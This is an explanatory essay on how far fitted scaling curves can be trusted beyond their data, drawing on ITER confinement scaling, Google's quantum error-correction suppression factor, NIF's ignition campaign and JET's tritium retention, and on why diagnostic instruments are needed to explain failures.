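The stated uncertainty grew as the analysis improved. The first refits gave intervals of only 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, with a warning that realistic ones were probably larger. This is partly because big tokamaks also tend to have large currents and strong heating, so the data cannot fully separate the effects of size, current and heating. Verdoolaege and Hall found that accounting for these correlations made the error bars about ten times larger.

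The exponent for radius has changed most, from 1.97 in the 1998 formula to 1.19 in the ITER-like variant. The exponent for current rose from 0.93 to 1.29, which largely offsets that drop for ITER because it has both a much larger radius and much more current than earlier machines. Between JET's record shot of 1997 and ITER, the old exponents multiply the confinement time by 4.2 for radius and 3.3 for current, or about 14 in all. The new ones give 2.4 and 5.2, or about 12. A fit can thus predict fairly well while being wrong about causes, provided that the new machine is an enlarged version of the old ones. Relying on the formula would be riskier for a small tokamak with a very strong field, which doesn't fit that pattern.

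To find the measurements behind the change, Hall and colleagues divided the database into points that weaken the dependence on size and points that do not, and fitted each group separately. For ITER, the first group predicts a confinement time of 1.9 seconds, which would mean a Q below 2. The second predicts 3.8 seconds, which would mean a Q of about 12. A classifier trained on the two groups put ITER in the second with 84% probability. This is encouraging, but the procedure selected the second group because it preserved the old trend, so its agreement with the 1998 formula does not independently confirm that formula. The classifier was also right only about three-quarters of the time on the existing data.

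Better evidence would have to come from outside the database. In *Effect of the plasma size on pedestal and global confinement*, Luda, Angioni and colleagues (2025) varied the size of a tokamak in a computer model based on the physics of the plasma's core and edge. Their results followed the 1998 formula closely and were more optimistic than the newer ITER-like fit. Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues, who presented ITPA20 in *The updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database* (2021), also call for data on "hidden variables", quantities that affect confinement but that few machines have recorded. More measurements of the usual kind won't settle the question if a hidden variable is responsible.

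More flexible curves can also extrapolate poorly. In *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on the database and tested them on groups of plasmas with extreme parameter values that they had excluded from training. The network that best fitted ordinary data gave erratic predictions for several of these groups. Predictions improved when the team used a power law for the main trend and trained the network only on the remaining errors. They conclude, however, that no correction can make up for machines or plasma conditions missing from the data.

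Their paper also describes how an exponent can stop applying. In ST40, a compact tokamak with a nearly spherical plasma, confinement rose as the magnetic field to the power of 2.3, up to 0.8 tesla. Above that, increasing the field made little or no difference. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted almost five times the confinement at double the field.

### Matched experiments

Physicists have a second way to predict ITER's confinement, which needs fewer measurements and relies more on theory. *The dimensionless scaling of ELMy H-mode confinement* (McDonald, 2006) compares it with testing a model in a wind tunnel. A small model is useful because engineers can set the conditions so that certain ratios match those of the full-sized object. The equations for the flow then have the same solution at both sizes.

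For plasmas with the same shape, magnetic geometry and pattern of heating, three such ratios remain in the theory. The relative gyroradius, ρ*, is the radius of the small circles that nuclei trace around magnetic field lines, divided by the minor radius of the plasma, *a*. It varies as √T/(aB), where T is temperature and B is magnetic field strength. The second ratio, β, is the plasma's pressure divided by the pressure of the magnetic field, and varies as nT/B², where n is density. Collisionality, ν*, measures how often particles collide and varies as na/T². If two plasmas have the same values for all three ratios, the product of magnetic field and confinement time, Bτ, should also be the same.

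Holding the three ratios fixed determines how density, temperature and magnetic field must vary with the tokamak's size. Fixed ρ* requires T to vary as a²B², and fixed β then requires density to vary as 1/a². Fixed collisionality in turn requires T to vary as 1/√a, so B must vary as 1/a^1.25. A tokamak half the size therefore needs four times the density, a temperature 41% higher and 2.4 times the field.

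Luce, Petty and colleagues (2002), in *Experimental validation of similarity in high-temperature plasmas*, tested this with two pairs of machines. JET's plasma had a minor radius of 0.97 metres and DIII-D's had 0.56. The rule calls for twice the field and three times the density in the smaller machine, so the teams ran JET at 1.05 tesla and DIII-D at 2.1. The confinement time was 0.26 seconds in JET and 0.122 in DIII-D, but the product of field and confinement time, Bτ, agreed to within 4%. In the other pair, DIII-D and the much smaller Alcator C-Mod, confinement times differed by a factor of nearly three, while Bτ differed by about 10%. Local measurements of heat flow also agreed, with larger uncertainties.

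This result justifies extrapolating in one variable instead of eight. Existing tokamaks can reproduce ITER's β and collisionality, but ITER's relative gyroradius, ρ*, is smaller than any of them can reach. Physicists can therefore hold the other dimensionless parameters at ITER's values and vary only ρ*. In experiments on DIII-D and JET, Bτ varied as ρ* to the power of −2.7. Extrapolating this trend to ITER gave a confinement time very close to the one from the database.

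The exponent reflects the size of the turbulent eddies that carry heat outward. Theory gives −3 if the eddies shrink with the gyroradius and −2 if they grow with the machine. Luce and colleagues put JET within a factor of four of the planned next machines in ρ*. A fourfold reduction in ρ* raises Bτ by a factor of 42 if the exponent is −2.7, but only 16 if it is −2. Simulations suggest that eddies that shrink with the gyroradius dominate below some critical value of ρ*. A larger machine should fall below that value, although researchers had not agreed on what it was when McDonald wrote.

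Extrapolations of this kind were in use before the 1998 formula. In *ITER Physics R&D Assessment for Confinement and Plasma Performance Projections*, Uckan (1992) extrapolated from similar plasmas in DIII-D and JET and projected that an ITER-like plasma could reach ignition or high Q at a plasma current of about 16 MA. The ITER design at the time called for 22 MA, while the machine now under construction is designed for 15 MA.

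The two methods give similar results for how confinement depends on size, but different results for pressure. In the 1998 formula, rewritten in terms of the three ratios, confinement falls almost in inverse proportion to β. When teams at JET and DIII-D varied β alone, confinement hardly changed, though it declined markedly in a similar experiment on JT-60U. McDonald traces part of the conflict to measurement errors and correlations in the database, and shows that the effect is much weaker in a fit that allows for errors in every variable. If the formula's dependence is right, Q can't go much above 10 at ITER's density limit, but with no dependence it could exceed 20.

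A trend measured far from the target conditions can mislead, as collisionality shows. In Alcator C-Mod, at 10 to 80 times ITER's collisionality, confinement fell in inverse proportion to collisionality, an exponent of −1. In JET's experiments, at one to four times ITER's value, the exponent was only about −0.27. The C-Mod measurement was sound, but it would have misled anyone who applied it to ITER.

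Matched experiments also assume the same pattern of heating in each machine. No present machine can imitate ITER's mostly self-heated plasma, so the agreement between the two methods gives no assurance about how that plasma will behave.

### Google's error suppression factor

Builders of quantum computers extrapolate with one number. They describe the size of a logical qubit by its code distance, *d*, which is odd for the codes discussed here. In the surface code, the layout Google uses, a logical qubit of distance *d* needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Roughly speaking, the logical qubit fails when (d + 1)/2 physical errors combine in an unlucky pattern, so a distance-7 code can fail after four errors and a distance-9 code after five.

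Each time the code distance increases by two, it takes one more simultaneous error to cause a logical failure. If errors are independent, this divides the logical error rate by a constant, the suppression factor Λ. Λ is therefore the logical error rate at one distance divided by the rate at a distance two larger. In theory, Λ is roughly the threshold error rate divided by the physical error rate. When Λ is above 1, larger codes have lower logical error rates. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* reports that Google's team measured Λ = 2.14, with a logical error rate of 0.143% per cycle at distance 7.

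To reach one error in a million cycles, the error rate has to fall by a factor of 1,430. Each increase of two in the code distance divides the rate by 2.14. Nine increases give a factor of 941, which isn't enough, and ten give 2,014. Ten increases take the distance from 7 to 27, which requires 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit. Google's own projection gives the same distance and qubit count.

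| Code distance | Physical qubits | Logical errors per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (measured) | 97 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 11 | 241 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 15 | 449 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 19 | 721 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 23 | 1,057 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 27 | 1,457 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The same arithmetic gives distance 51 and 5,201 physical qubits for one error in ten billion, which many applications require.

The measurements behind this table cover only distances 3, 5 and 7, so it extrapolates ten steps from two, and small errors in Λ compound with each step. A decoder is a program that works out from the checks which errors have occurred. With the team's second decoder, Λ was 2.04 and the distance-7 error rate was 0.171%, which raises the requirement to distance 29 and 1,681 qubits. Their simulation of the chip with the same decoder gave a Λ of 2.25. That gap of 10% per step becomes a factor of 2.7 after ten steps. For a related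 72-qubit chip, the model built from the errors of individual components overestimated Λ by 20%, so it left out some source of error.

The calculation also assumes that error rates don't drift. Researchers find the error per cycle by running many cycles, counting failures and fitting a curve. *Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors* (2025) points out that the usual curve is valid only if the error rate stays the same from cycle to cycle. Google's team checked for slower changes by repeating the experiment 16 times over 15 hours, with recalibrations in between. Λ averaged 2.18 and stayed well above 1. The physical checks also detected errors more often in larger codes, 7.7% of the time at distance 3 and 8.7% at distance 7. The team expects this increase to level off on bigger chips, but they would need those chips to confirm it.

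Improving the qubits would take fewer resources than adding more of them. Halving the physical error rate should cut the logical error rate of a distance-27 code by a factor of 2 to the 14th power, or about 16,000, because fourteen physical errors have to coincide to cause a logical error. But when the team deliberately added errors to the chip, the measured exponent was only about 80% of the ideal. At distance 27, that would reduce the improvement to a factor of about 2,400. The team suspects that correlated errors caused the shortfall.

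### The error floor

Google checked the far end of such a curve without building 1,457 qubits by using a repetition code, which protects against only one of the two basic kinds of qubit error. It therefore needs far fewer qubits at a given distance, and its suppression factor is much higher. The team ran the code at distance 29 on the 72-qubit chip and extracted the results for smaller distances from the same data.

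Between distances 5 and 11, the error rate fell by a factor of 8.4 at each step, as the theory predicts. Another nine steps should have lowered it by a further factor of 200 million. Instead, the curve began to flatten beyond distance 15 and levelled off at about one error in ten billion cycles. The hourly radiation bursts caused this floor. They came about once in three billion cycles, which is close to the observed error rate if the decoder corrects some of them. Each burst disturbed around 30 neighbouring qubits at once, so making the code a little larger did not help much.

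On Google's previous generation of chips, which had bursts about every ten seconds, the floor was near one in a million, the target in the calculation above. A team that had measured Λ on those chips and built a distance-27 code would have used more than a thousand qubits only to reach a limit unrelated to distance. Short experiments at distances 3 to 7 would not have revealed this limit, because errors there are a thousand times more common than the bursts.

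Engineers can lower an error floor once they know its cause, and the redesigned qubits lowered this one ten-thousandfold. Using a more sensitive measurement, Kurilovich and colleagues counted 101 radiation bursts in two hours, or one every 71 seconds, so the error-correction data had shown only the worst of them. Vibration from the refrigerator that cools the chip also causes correlated errors, as Binney, Pinckney and colleagues (2026) describe in *Distinguishing types of correlated errors in superconducting qubits*. Λ contains no information about how often radiation or vibration will cause errors, so each needs its own estimate.

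### A prediction that failed

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to heat the inside of a small metal can, and the resulting X-rays crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium until it fuses. Computer models built on years of lower-energy experiments had predicted that pulses of 1.8 megajoules would ignite the fuel and release more energy than the laser delivered, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*. The laser met its specifications, but the 2010 to 2012 campaign ended without ignition. Callahan (2013), a physicist on the project, estimated that the best shots fell short by a factor of two to three in pressure and five to ten in yield. A review for the Department of Energy concluded that the capsules had not behaved as the models predicted. Less of the laser's energy reached the capsule than expected, the capsule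 imploded too slowly, and material from its shell mixed into the fuel.

The reviewers could be this specific because the facility had the instruments to compare prediction and result at each stage of the implosion. The *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* counts more than 50 diagnostic systems. In May 2012, a workshop assigned one panel to each of four stages and another to the computer models, and each panel drew up research priorities (*Science of Fusion Ignition on NIF*). The laboratory then slowed its experiments to find out what had gone wrong (*NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, Physics Today, 2012). AIP reported that in 2016 the government was still asking whether the facility could achieve ignition in its existing form. Kritcher, who worked on the later capsules, describes a series of designs in which each improvement came from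 new understanding. NIF achieved ignition in December 2022.

### How far to trust a curve

The three cases support trusting a fitted curve only about as far beyond its data as the data themselves extend, and only while there is reason to think the same process still sets the limit. Past that point, the curve is a hypothesis to test on the next machine. The exact distance is a matter of judgement, since three cases are too few to determine it. The limiting process changed at NIF, where losses and mixing that the models had underestimated kept the fuel from igniting, and in Google's repetition code, where rare bursts replaced ordinary errors as the limit.

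ITER's step is near the limit of what the rule allows. DIII-D and JET together cover a factor of three in relative gyroradius, and ITER lies up to a factor of four beyond JET. The 1,457-qubit estimate goes well past the limit, because it extrapolates ten steps in code distance from two measured steps. Google's engineers can test the extrapolation long before they build a distance-27 code, since the same curve predicts error rates of 0.067% per cycle at distance 9 and 0.031% at distance 11.

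## Fitting instruments that can explain a failure

If a larger chip misses those predicted error rates, its builders will know that the curve was wrong, but they will need other measurements to find out why. They can make those measurements only if the equipment is already installed.

Instruments on a large experiment do three jobs. Some protect the machine, such as an infrared camera that triggers a shutdown before a wall tile melts. Some measure its performance, such as the neutron counters that give a tokamak's fusion power. Others explain that performance by showing where in the system something happened, when, and what came just before it. *Chapter 7* of a series on ITER's physics (Donné, Costley and colleagues, 2007) uses a similar division into machine protection, plasma control and physics evaluation. Many instruments do more than one job. A single neutron counter measures performance,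 while a row of them aimed along different lines through the plasma also shows where fusion takes place.

Engineers need an explanation before they can change a design sensibly. Suppose a plasma holds its heat 20% less well than predicted. If that is all the engineers know, they can build a bigger machine or add heating, which compensates for the loss without fixing its cause. If temperature measurements show that the loss is at the plasma's edge, they can work on the edge. Protective instruments don't help much with this diagnosis, since they are designed to end the experiment before it does damage. A total score, whether a tokamak's fusion power or an AI model's test result, doesn't show what caused a shortfall.

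### What a large tokamak measures

The table gives some of the measurements that Donné and colleagues specify for ITER, with the questions they help to settle.

| Quantity | Time resolution or frequency | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Electron temperature and density, from centre to edge | 10 milliseconds | Is the plasma losing heat from its core or its edge? |
| Slow magnetic fluctuations | up to 3 kHz | Is an instability growing that could end in a disruption? |
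| Fast fluctuations | 30 to 300 kHz | Are alpha particles setting off waves? |
| Neutrons | 1 millisecond | How much fusion is there, and where? |
| Impurities (beryllium, carbon, tungsten and others) | 10 milliseconds | Which wall material is getting into the plasma? |
| Radiated power | 10 milliseconds | Are impurities cooling the plasma? |
| Divertor surface temperature | 2 milliseconds, or 20 microseconds when very hot | Could a burst of heat melt the surface? |
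| Divertor erosion | once per pulse | How long will the surface last? |

Physicists measure a plasma's temperature and density by firing a laser through it and collecting the light that its electrons scatter. Faster electrons spread the light over a wider range of wavelengths, so the width of the spectrum gives the temperature, and the brightness of the scattered light gives the density. Spectrometers identify impurities by the wavelengths that each element emits. ITER's spectrometers must detect tungsten at concentrations of one part in a million.

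Each instrument's specifications depend on the questions researchers need to answer with it. ITER should hold its heat for about three seconds, so taking a profile every 10 milliseconds gives about 300 in that time, enough to watch a change develop. In the core, 30 points across the profile are enough to resolve its fine structure. At the edge, where temperature and density fall steeply, the points need to be 5 millimetres apart. ITER's staff write a justification for each measurement, including what they would lose without it.

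Rimini reports that JET's designers planned about 30 diagnostic systems and that the machine had about 90 by the end. ITER will have 60 instruments measuring 101 parameters, according to ITER's *Diagnostics*, while an earlier ITER design document lists 46 systems. These counts are only roughly comparable, because one "system" may contain a single detector or hundreds of coils. ITER will measure most of the important quantities with more than one instrument, ideally using different methods, so that a faulty sensor is not mistaken for a change in the plasma. ITER's partners supply the equipment in kind, which spreads its cost over seven budgets. Counsell, Perez Lasala and colleagues report in *Advances in European In-Kind Contributions to Plasma Diagnostics and Port Integration* that Europe provides about a quarter of the main measurements.

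### The tritium in JET's carbon wall

JET's first tritium experiment, in 1991, put about 5 milligrams of tritium into the vessel. The 1997 campaign used 35 grams, 7,000 times as much. Tritium is radioactive and scarce, so the laboratory's gas-handling plant tracked how much went in and came out. *Overview of fuel retention and recovery in JET DT operation* (Widdowson, Brezinsek and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 grams, or 40%, remained in the vessel when the tritium shots ended. *Long Term Tritium Trapping in TFTR and JET* (Skinner, Gentile and colleagues) gives 11.5 grams. The operators then ran the machine on deuterium and hydrogen for about three months to flush the tritium out, which left 6.2 grams.

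During the clean-up, the plasma measurements alone would have misleadingly suggested that the vessel was nearly clean. Within a few days, tritium made up less than 1% of the plasma, just as it had after the 1991 test. But the gas accounts showed that the vessel still held about 17% of the tritium injected, well above what the 1991 results had suggested.

*Tritium Inventory in the First Wall of JET* (Peacock et al., 2000) describes the search for the missing tritium. Neutrons from the campaign had made the inside of the vessel too radioactive for people to enter, so a remotely operated arm removed tiles and collected loose material with a specially built vacuum cleaner. In the cool, shadowed parts of the inner divertor, the team found carbon films that had peeled into flakes about 40 micrometres thick. The team had planned to take only samples, but the flakes held so much tritium that they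 tried to collect all they could reach.

The team weighed the flakes and put them in a calorimeter, which measures the heat from radioactive decay. A third of a gram of tritium gives off about a tenth of a watt, and the method is usually accurate to within 1%. The two batches weighed 154 grams and contained 0.52 grams of tritium. From photographs and observation, the team estimated that the vacuum cleaner had picked up 35% of the deposits, which implied a total of about 1.5 grams of tritium. Their accounts at the end of the shutdown were as follows.

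| Location | Tritium (grams) |
|---|---|
| Gas released during the shutdown | 2.0 |
| Flakes and films in the inner divertor | 1.5 |
| All wall and divertor tiles | 0.1 |
| Passed through the vessel wall | 0.1 |
| Dust | under 0.01 |
| Not found | 2.4 |

The largest entry was unaccounted-for tritium. A year later, engineers put an endoscope into the space below the divertor and saw large quantities of flakes, possibly enough to hold the missing tritium. Peacock and colleagues would not rule out other sources until someone could collect and measure the flakes. Later analysis supported their explanation. Skinner and colleagues report that more than 95% of JET's tritium was in loose material such as flakes and dust.

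The JET team used the 1991 test to predict where tritium would collect, and got it wrong. Extrapolating from tiles removed after that test, they expected the tiles to hold about 1 gram after the 1997 campaign, ten times what they found. They also expected tritium to leak out of the opened vessel at a twentieth of the actual rate. JET had no divertor in 1991, so the cold surfaces where most of the tritium later collected did not yet exist. The first test was a poor guide to the second because both the amount of tritium and the shape of the machine had changed.

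The location of the tritium showed how it had got there. Plasma knocked carbon off the walls, and the carbon drifted to the inner divertor and settled, taking hydrogen, deuterium and tritium with it. On hot surfaces facing the plasma, the carbon films held at most 0.4 atoms of deuterium per atom of carbon. On cooler hidden surfaces, where the plasma could not reach to drive the fuel out again, they held 0.7 to 0.8. Better cleaning of the visible tiles would therefore have done little, and new films would keep forming and trapping tritium as long as the wall supplied carbon.

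Tritium retention would be a worse problem in a reactor than in JET, where tritium made up only 2.3% of the gas used during the campaign. Skinner and colleagues estimated that ITER, with the carbon divertor surfaces then planned, would reach its safety limit for tritium in the vessel after about 100 pulses. Hawryluk called the amounts left after cleaning in TFTR (16%) and JET (12%) unacceptable for a future machine. Skinner and colleagues recommended testing the planned beryllium wall on JET first.

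### The metal wall

JET closed in 2009 for 18 months of work, most of it done by remote handling. Engineers replaced the carbon tiles with beryllium in the main chamber and tungsten in the divertor, the combination then planned for ITER. The ITER project has since chosen tungsten for the main chamber too. Studies had predicted that ITER could run more than ten times as long between cleanings with beryllium and tungsten as with carbon everywhere.

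Before removing the carbon, the team ran a set of reference shots so that the comparison would be fair. With the new wall in place, they repeated similar shots in series of 9 to 35 and compared the amount of deuterium injected with the amount recovered. *Fuel Retention Studies with the ITER-like Wall in JET* (Brezinsek, Loarer et al., 2012) gives the results below, in units of 10¹⁹ atoms trapped per second of plasma.

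| Plasma | Carbon wall | Metal wall | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly heated (0.5 MW) | 127 | 4.8 | 26-fold |
| H-mode with small edge bursts (5 MW) | 137 | 7.2 | 19-fold |
| H-mode with large edge bursts (12 MW) | 197 | 16 | 12-fold |

The amount of carbon reaching the edge of the plasma also fell at least tenfold, as expected if carbon was the cause. According to Widdowson and colleagues, the redesign reduced deuterium retention as intended, from roughly 20% to 2% of the amount injected.

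It also made the plasma worse at holding its heat. Physicists measure this with H98, the measured confinement time divided by the time the 1998 formula predicts. *Global and Pedestal Confinement in JET with a Metallic Wall* (Beurskens, Frassinetti and colleagues, 2012) compared 115 plasmas from the carbon years with more than 400 from the new machine. In the kind of plasma ITER is meant to use, H98 was typically 1.0 with carbon and 0.8 with metal. A 20% shortfall would reduce ITER's Q from 10 to about 5, by the same rough arithmetic that gave a Q of 6 for a 14% shortfall.

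Measurements from the plasma's centre to its edge showed that most of the loss was at the edge. An H-mode plasma has a thin insulating layer there, across which the pressure rises steeply. Physicists call this rise the pedestal because the pressure in the rest of the plasma sits on top of it. Beurskens and colleagues found that the pedestal's density had hardly changed but its temperature had dropped. In one matched pair of plasmas, the edge bursts changed from large to small and frequent at a pedestal temperature of about 7.5 million degrees with the carbon wall and 3.2 million with the metal one. The existing model of that transition could not explain such a large difference.

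Part of the cause was the extra gas that operators injected to keep out tungsten, which radiates strongly and cools the plasma. When Beurskens and colleagues compared plasmas with similar amounts of gas, most of the difference disappeared. But in strongly shaped plasmas, the type closest to ITER's, H98 was still 10 to 30% lower. Something else about the wall was affecting the edge of those plasmas, and Beurskens and colleagues did not establish what it was.

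Even this incomplete diagnosis gave the physicists something to work on. They added nitrogen, which recovered much of the lost confinement, and used radio waves to heat the core and control the tungsten there. The pedestal also weakened in a different type of plasma, with a lower current for its magnetic field and a specially shaped current profile, but a steeper rise in pressure towards the centre made up for it. JET kept its metal wall and later set its fusion energy records with it. With only the H98 score, the physicists could easily have blamed the wall as a whole and considered going back to carbon.

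The new wall also made protective instruments more important. Rimini reports that the share of shots ending in an unplanned disruption rose from about 3% to 10–15%, partly because the operators had to relearn the machine. In the old plasmas, carbon had radiated away much of the energy during a disruption, spreading it over the walls. Without carbon, more heat struck small areas and could melt the beryllium. The operators therefore needed software that could detect an approaching disruption in time to inject a large puff of gas, which radiated the energy away as carbon had done by accident.

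### Error budgets and error records in quantum processors

Builders of quantum processors collect three main kinds of diagnostic data. The most basic comes from calibration. Before using a chip, they find the frequency of each qubit, adjust the length and strength of the pulses that control it, and measure how long it keeps its state and how often they misread that state. Repeating these measurements shows which qubits are drifting.

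A second set of tests measures individual operations. In randomised benchmarking, engineers apply a random sequence of operations to a qubit, then one more that should return it to its starting state, and check whether it does. They repeat this with longer sequences. For a single qubit, the chance of success after *m* operations falls as ½ + ½*p*^*m*, and the average error per operation is (1 − *p*)/2. With an error of 0.1%, *p* is 0.998, so the qubit returns to its starting state about 91% of the time after 100 operations and 57% after 1,000. Errors in preparing and reading the qubit affect short and long sequences alike, so the rate of decline reflects only errors in the operations.

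Engineers then combine these results in an error budget, which assigns the error of the whole system to its parts. For the surface code, it is convenient to work with 1/Λ, the fraction of the logical error rate that remains when the code distance increases by two. This fraction is roughly proportional to the physical error rate, so the contributions of different operations approximately add up:

1/Λ ≈ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

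Each *p* is the measured error rate of one kind of operation. Engineers find its weight *w* by raising that error rate slightly in a simulation and seeing how much 1/Λ increases.

Suppose a chip has a Λ of 2, so that 1/Λ is 0.5. Of that 0.5, the budget assigns 0.25 to operations on pairs of qubits and 0.05 to misreading. Halving the errors in the paired operations would raise Λ to 2.7, while halving the misreading errors would raise it only to 2.1. Engineers who knew only the overall score, Λ, could not tell which errors to work on.

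A budget is also useful when its parts don't add up to the measured total. The component model of Google's 72-qubit chip overestimated Λ by 20%, so it accounted for only five-sixths of the measured 1/Λ. The remaining sixth came from something that tests on the separate parts had missed, such as an interaction between operations running at the same time. Engineers can look for such interactions by benchmarking neighbouring qubits together and comparing the results with those from testing each one alone.

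The error-correction checks provide a third source. In a distance-7 surface code, 49 qubits hold the data and 48 others check them. Each cycle, the control system reads the 48 checks and notes which have changed since the last cycle. In Google's experiment, about 8.7% of the checks detected an error in a typical cycle, or roughly four of the 48. Two distant checks that each fire 8.7% of the time should fire together in about 0.8% of cycles if their errors are independent. If they do so much more often, they probably share a cause. (Neighbouring checks often fire together because a single error can set off both.)

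These records revealed the hourly bursts that limited Google's repetition code, even though engineers had already redesigned the chips' qubits to withstand radiation. Ordinary benchmarks would almost certainly have missed them. Even if every operation failed during a millisecond-long burst once an hour, the average error rate would rise by only about 3 in 10 million, while a typical error rate for two-qubit operations is about 1 in 1,000. A one-minute test would have less than a 2% chance of containing a burst.

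The earlier radiation test, which set qubits to 1 and counted how many fell to 0, could not have found these bursts either, however long it ran. The bursts shifted the qubits' frequencies, which has no effect on a qubit set to 1 but makes the two parts of a combination of 0 and 1 drift out of step. A shift of 100 kilohertz, for example, puts them a tenth of a turn out of step in one microsecond, about the length of one error-correction cycle. The checks detected the resulting errors because error correction depends on keeping such combinations intact.

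The records showed which qubits failed together, which strongly suggested a common physical cause but did not identify it. Kurilovich and colleagues identified it by measuring frequency. Engineers could then target the qubits' sensitivity to frequency shifts, which further protection against energy loss would not have fixed.

### Making room for instruments

Engineers have to plan many instruments before they build the machine. Donné and colleagues argue that ITER's designers must include diagnostics at every stage, because a sensor needs a line of sight, a path for its cables and protection from heat and radiation. Many of ITER's magnetic sensors sit behind the blocks that line the vessel, where repairs will be extremely difficult or impossible. Total neutron exposure will be about 10,000 times higher than in the harshest existing machines, and pulses about 100 times longer.

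Those conditions can make an instrument show a change that has not happened. Radiation and uneven heating produce small voltages in the sensors' cables, typically between a tenth of a microvolt and ten microvolts. During long pulses, more than half a microvolt in the main magnetic coils makes the plasma's apparent position drift too far. ITER's engineers learned of some of these effects only by putting test coils in fission reactors. A less accurate position would force operators to leave more room between the plasma and the wall, which can reduce performance.

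Good instruments also take up space and money that could go toward performance. ITER gives priority to measurements that protect the machine, then to those for basic control, then to those for advanced control. Physicists will get most of their explanatory data from the same instruments, sometimes at a finer resolution than protection or control would need. This order is sensible for a machine that one bad disruption could damage, but it leaves the extra resolution, and the few instruments used only for explanation, at risk of being cut when budgets tighten. ITER's written justifications offer some protection, since anyone who wants to cut an instrument can see which question will go unanswered.

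Adding instruments later is sometimes possible. Keilhacker credits JET's success partly to a flexible design that allowed major changes at reasonable cost, and recommends the same for ITER. But JET could not measure trapped tritium in place until 2023, its last year of operation, when a new system fired a laser at a 3-millimetre spot on the divertor and measured the gas that came off. In 1997 the team had to wait for a shutdown and send in a robot.

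An instrument that works at one stage may also fail at the next. In 2012 JET's staff pumped gas out of the vessel to a separate plant to measure how much deuterium the metal wall had trapped, with an uncertainty of 1.2%. The plant's tritium-safe pipework and strict accounting schedule ruled out this method during the later tritium campaigns, so they measured the gas inside the vessel instead. Matveev, Zlobinski and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Fuel Retention and Recovery in JET with Be-W Wall*, conclude that the wall trapped less than 4% of the fuel in nearly pure deuterium or tritium, but the results for the mixture a reactor would burn were too uncertain to use. One difficulty was that the instrument could not distinguish a molecule of hydrogen and tritium from a molecule of two deuterium atoms, because their masses are almost the same.

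The metal wall's success also made the measurement harder. The team calculated the trapped fuel by subtracting what they recovered from what they had injected. An error of two units hardly matters when the wall traps 40 of every 100 units injected, but it is as large as the amount being measured when the wall traps only two.

Pressure to remove instruments will probably grow when experimental machines become products. In a fusion power plant, every opening for a diagnostic takes wall area from the blanket that breeds the plant's tritium. In a quantum computer, calibration and special tests take time that customers will want for calculations. Builders may also believe they have already found the important faults. But commercial machines will run for much longer than their prototypes, and there will be more of them, so rare faults that never appeared in a prototype are more likely to occur.

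Error-correction checks are less likely to be removed, because the computer cannot correct its errors without them. An operator can still discard their results after each calculation. And frequency measurements like those of Kurilovich and colleagues require the operator to stop running calculations and use the qubits as detectors.

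## Raising a machine to full power in phases: ITER's research plan

ITER will start up with about 60% of its planned diagnostics. Engineers will add the rest later, along with more heating, a new inner wall and most of the equipment for handling tritium, because they expect to need about ten years to get from the first plasma to 500 megawatts of fusion power. Their published research plan gives the order of the experiments, the heating for each phase and the number of neutrons each phase may produce. It is probably the most complete written example of scaling up a single machine in stages.

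### The 2016 plan and the 2024 plan

ITER's staff drew up the current plan in 2024 to replace one from 2016. The earlier plan aimed for a first plasma in 2025, before much of the machine's equipment was installed. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* describes that plasma as a brief test at 100,000 amperes, less than 1% of the full current. Crews would then have spent years finishing the machine, with two experimental campaigns along the way, and would have begun burning deuterium and tritium in 2035. The first plasma would have shown that the magnets, vacuum pumps and controls worked together, but its value was otherwise mostly symbolic because such a small current reveals almost nothing about how a hot plasma behaves at ITER's size.

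In a December 2021 letter, printed in the *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023), the US Department of Energy described ITER as more than 70% complete for first plasma. Five months later, crews lowered the first of nine wedge-shaped modules into the assembly pit. *Status of ITER* (Abreu and Pitts, 2026) reports that engineers then judged the welds between neighbouring sections of the vacuum vessel too difficult to make in place, because the edges were the wrong shape. Gaps and misalignments reached two centimetres, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The crews had to lift the module out and take it apart.

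Inspectors also found leaks in the thermal shields, the panels that keep heat away from the superconducting magnets. Chlorine residues from manufacturing helped crack the cooling pipes, and workers had to replace about 23 kilometres of them. Abreu and Pitts write that this fault would have made the fully assembled tokamak inoperable.

Licensing was also difficult. Abreu and Pitts call demonstrating ITER's safety "in one go" very challenging because the machine is so far beyond existing ones. Under the new plan, the French nuclear regulator will first assess a limited programme, and its results will help to set the licence for the next.

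The repairs delayed the core of the machine, but suppliers could keep building the heating and other equipment. Loarte, Pitts and colleagues (2025), in *The new ITER baseline, research plan and open R&D issues*, explain that ITER can therefore start with much more equipment installed than the 2016 plan allowed. The new plan delays the first plasma by nine years, to October 2034, but the first tritium campaign by only four, to September 2039.

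| Phase | Planned start | External heating | Main goal | Neutron limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Research Operation | 2034 | 50 MW | Full current and field in hydrogen, H-mode in deuterium at half of each | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| DT-1 | 2039 | 103–120 MW | 500 MW of fusion power at Q ≥ 10 for at least 300 seconds | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| DT-2 | about 2049 | up to 136 MW | Q ≥ 5 for 1,000 and then 3,000 seconds | 3 × 10²⁷ |

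### Start of Research Operation

Before the first plasma, engineers will spend 18 months pumping out the vessel, testing the control systems and running the magnets at full current. During this time they must also give the regulator the test results it needs to authorise deuterium plasmas. The first research phase then lasts 27 months. It has 40 megawatts of microwave heating, which acts on the electrons, and 10 megawatts of radio-wave heating, which can act on the ions. Yoon, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 New Baseline ITER Research Plan*, set out the experiments in this order:

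1. hydrogen at half the full magnetic field (2.65 tesla), at currents of 3.5 MA and then up to 7.5 MA;
2. hydrogen at full field (5.3 tesla) and up to 7.5 MA;
3. deuterium at half field, in H-mode, at up to 5 MA and then 7.5 MA;
4. hydrogen at half field again, to finish any work left over from the first step;
5. hydrogen at full field, from 7.5 to 15 MA in steps of 2.5 MA.

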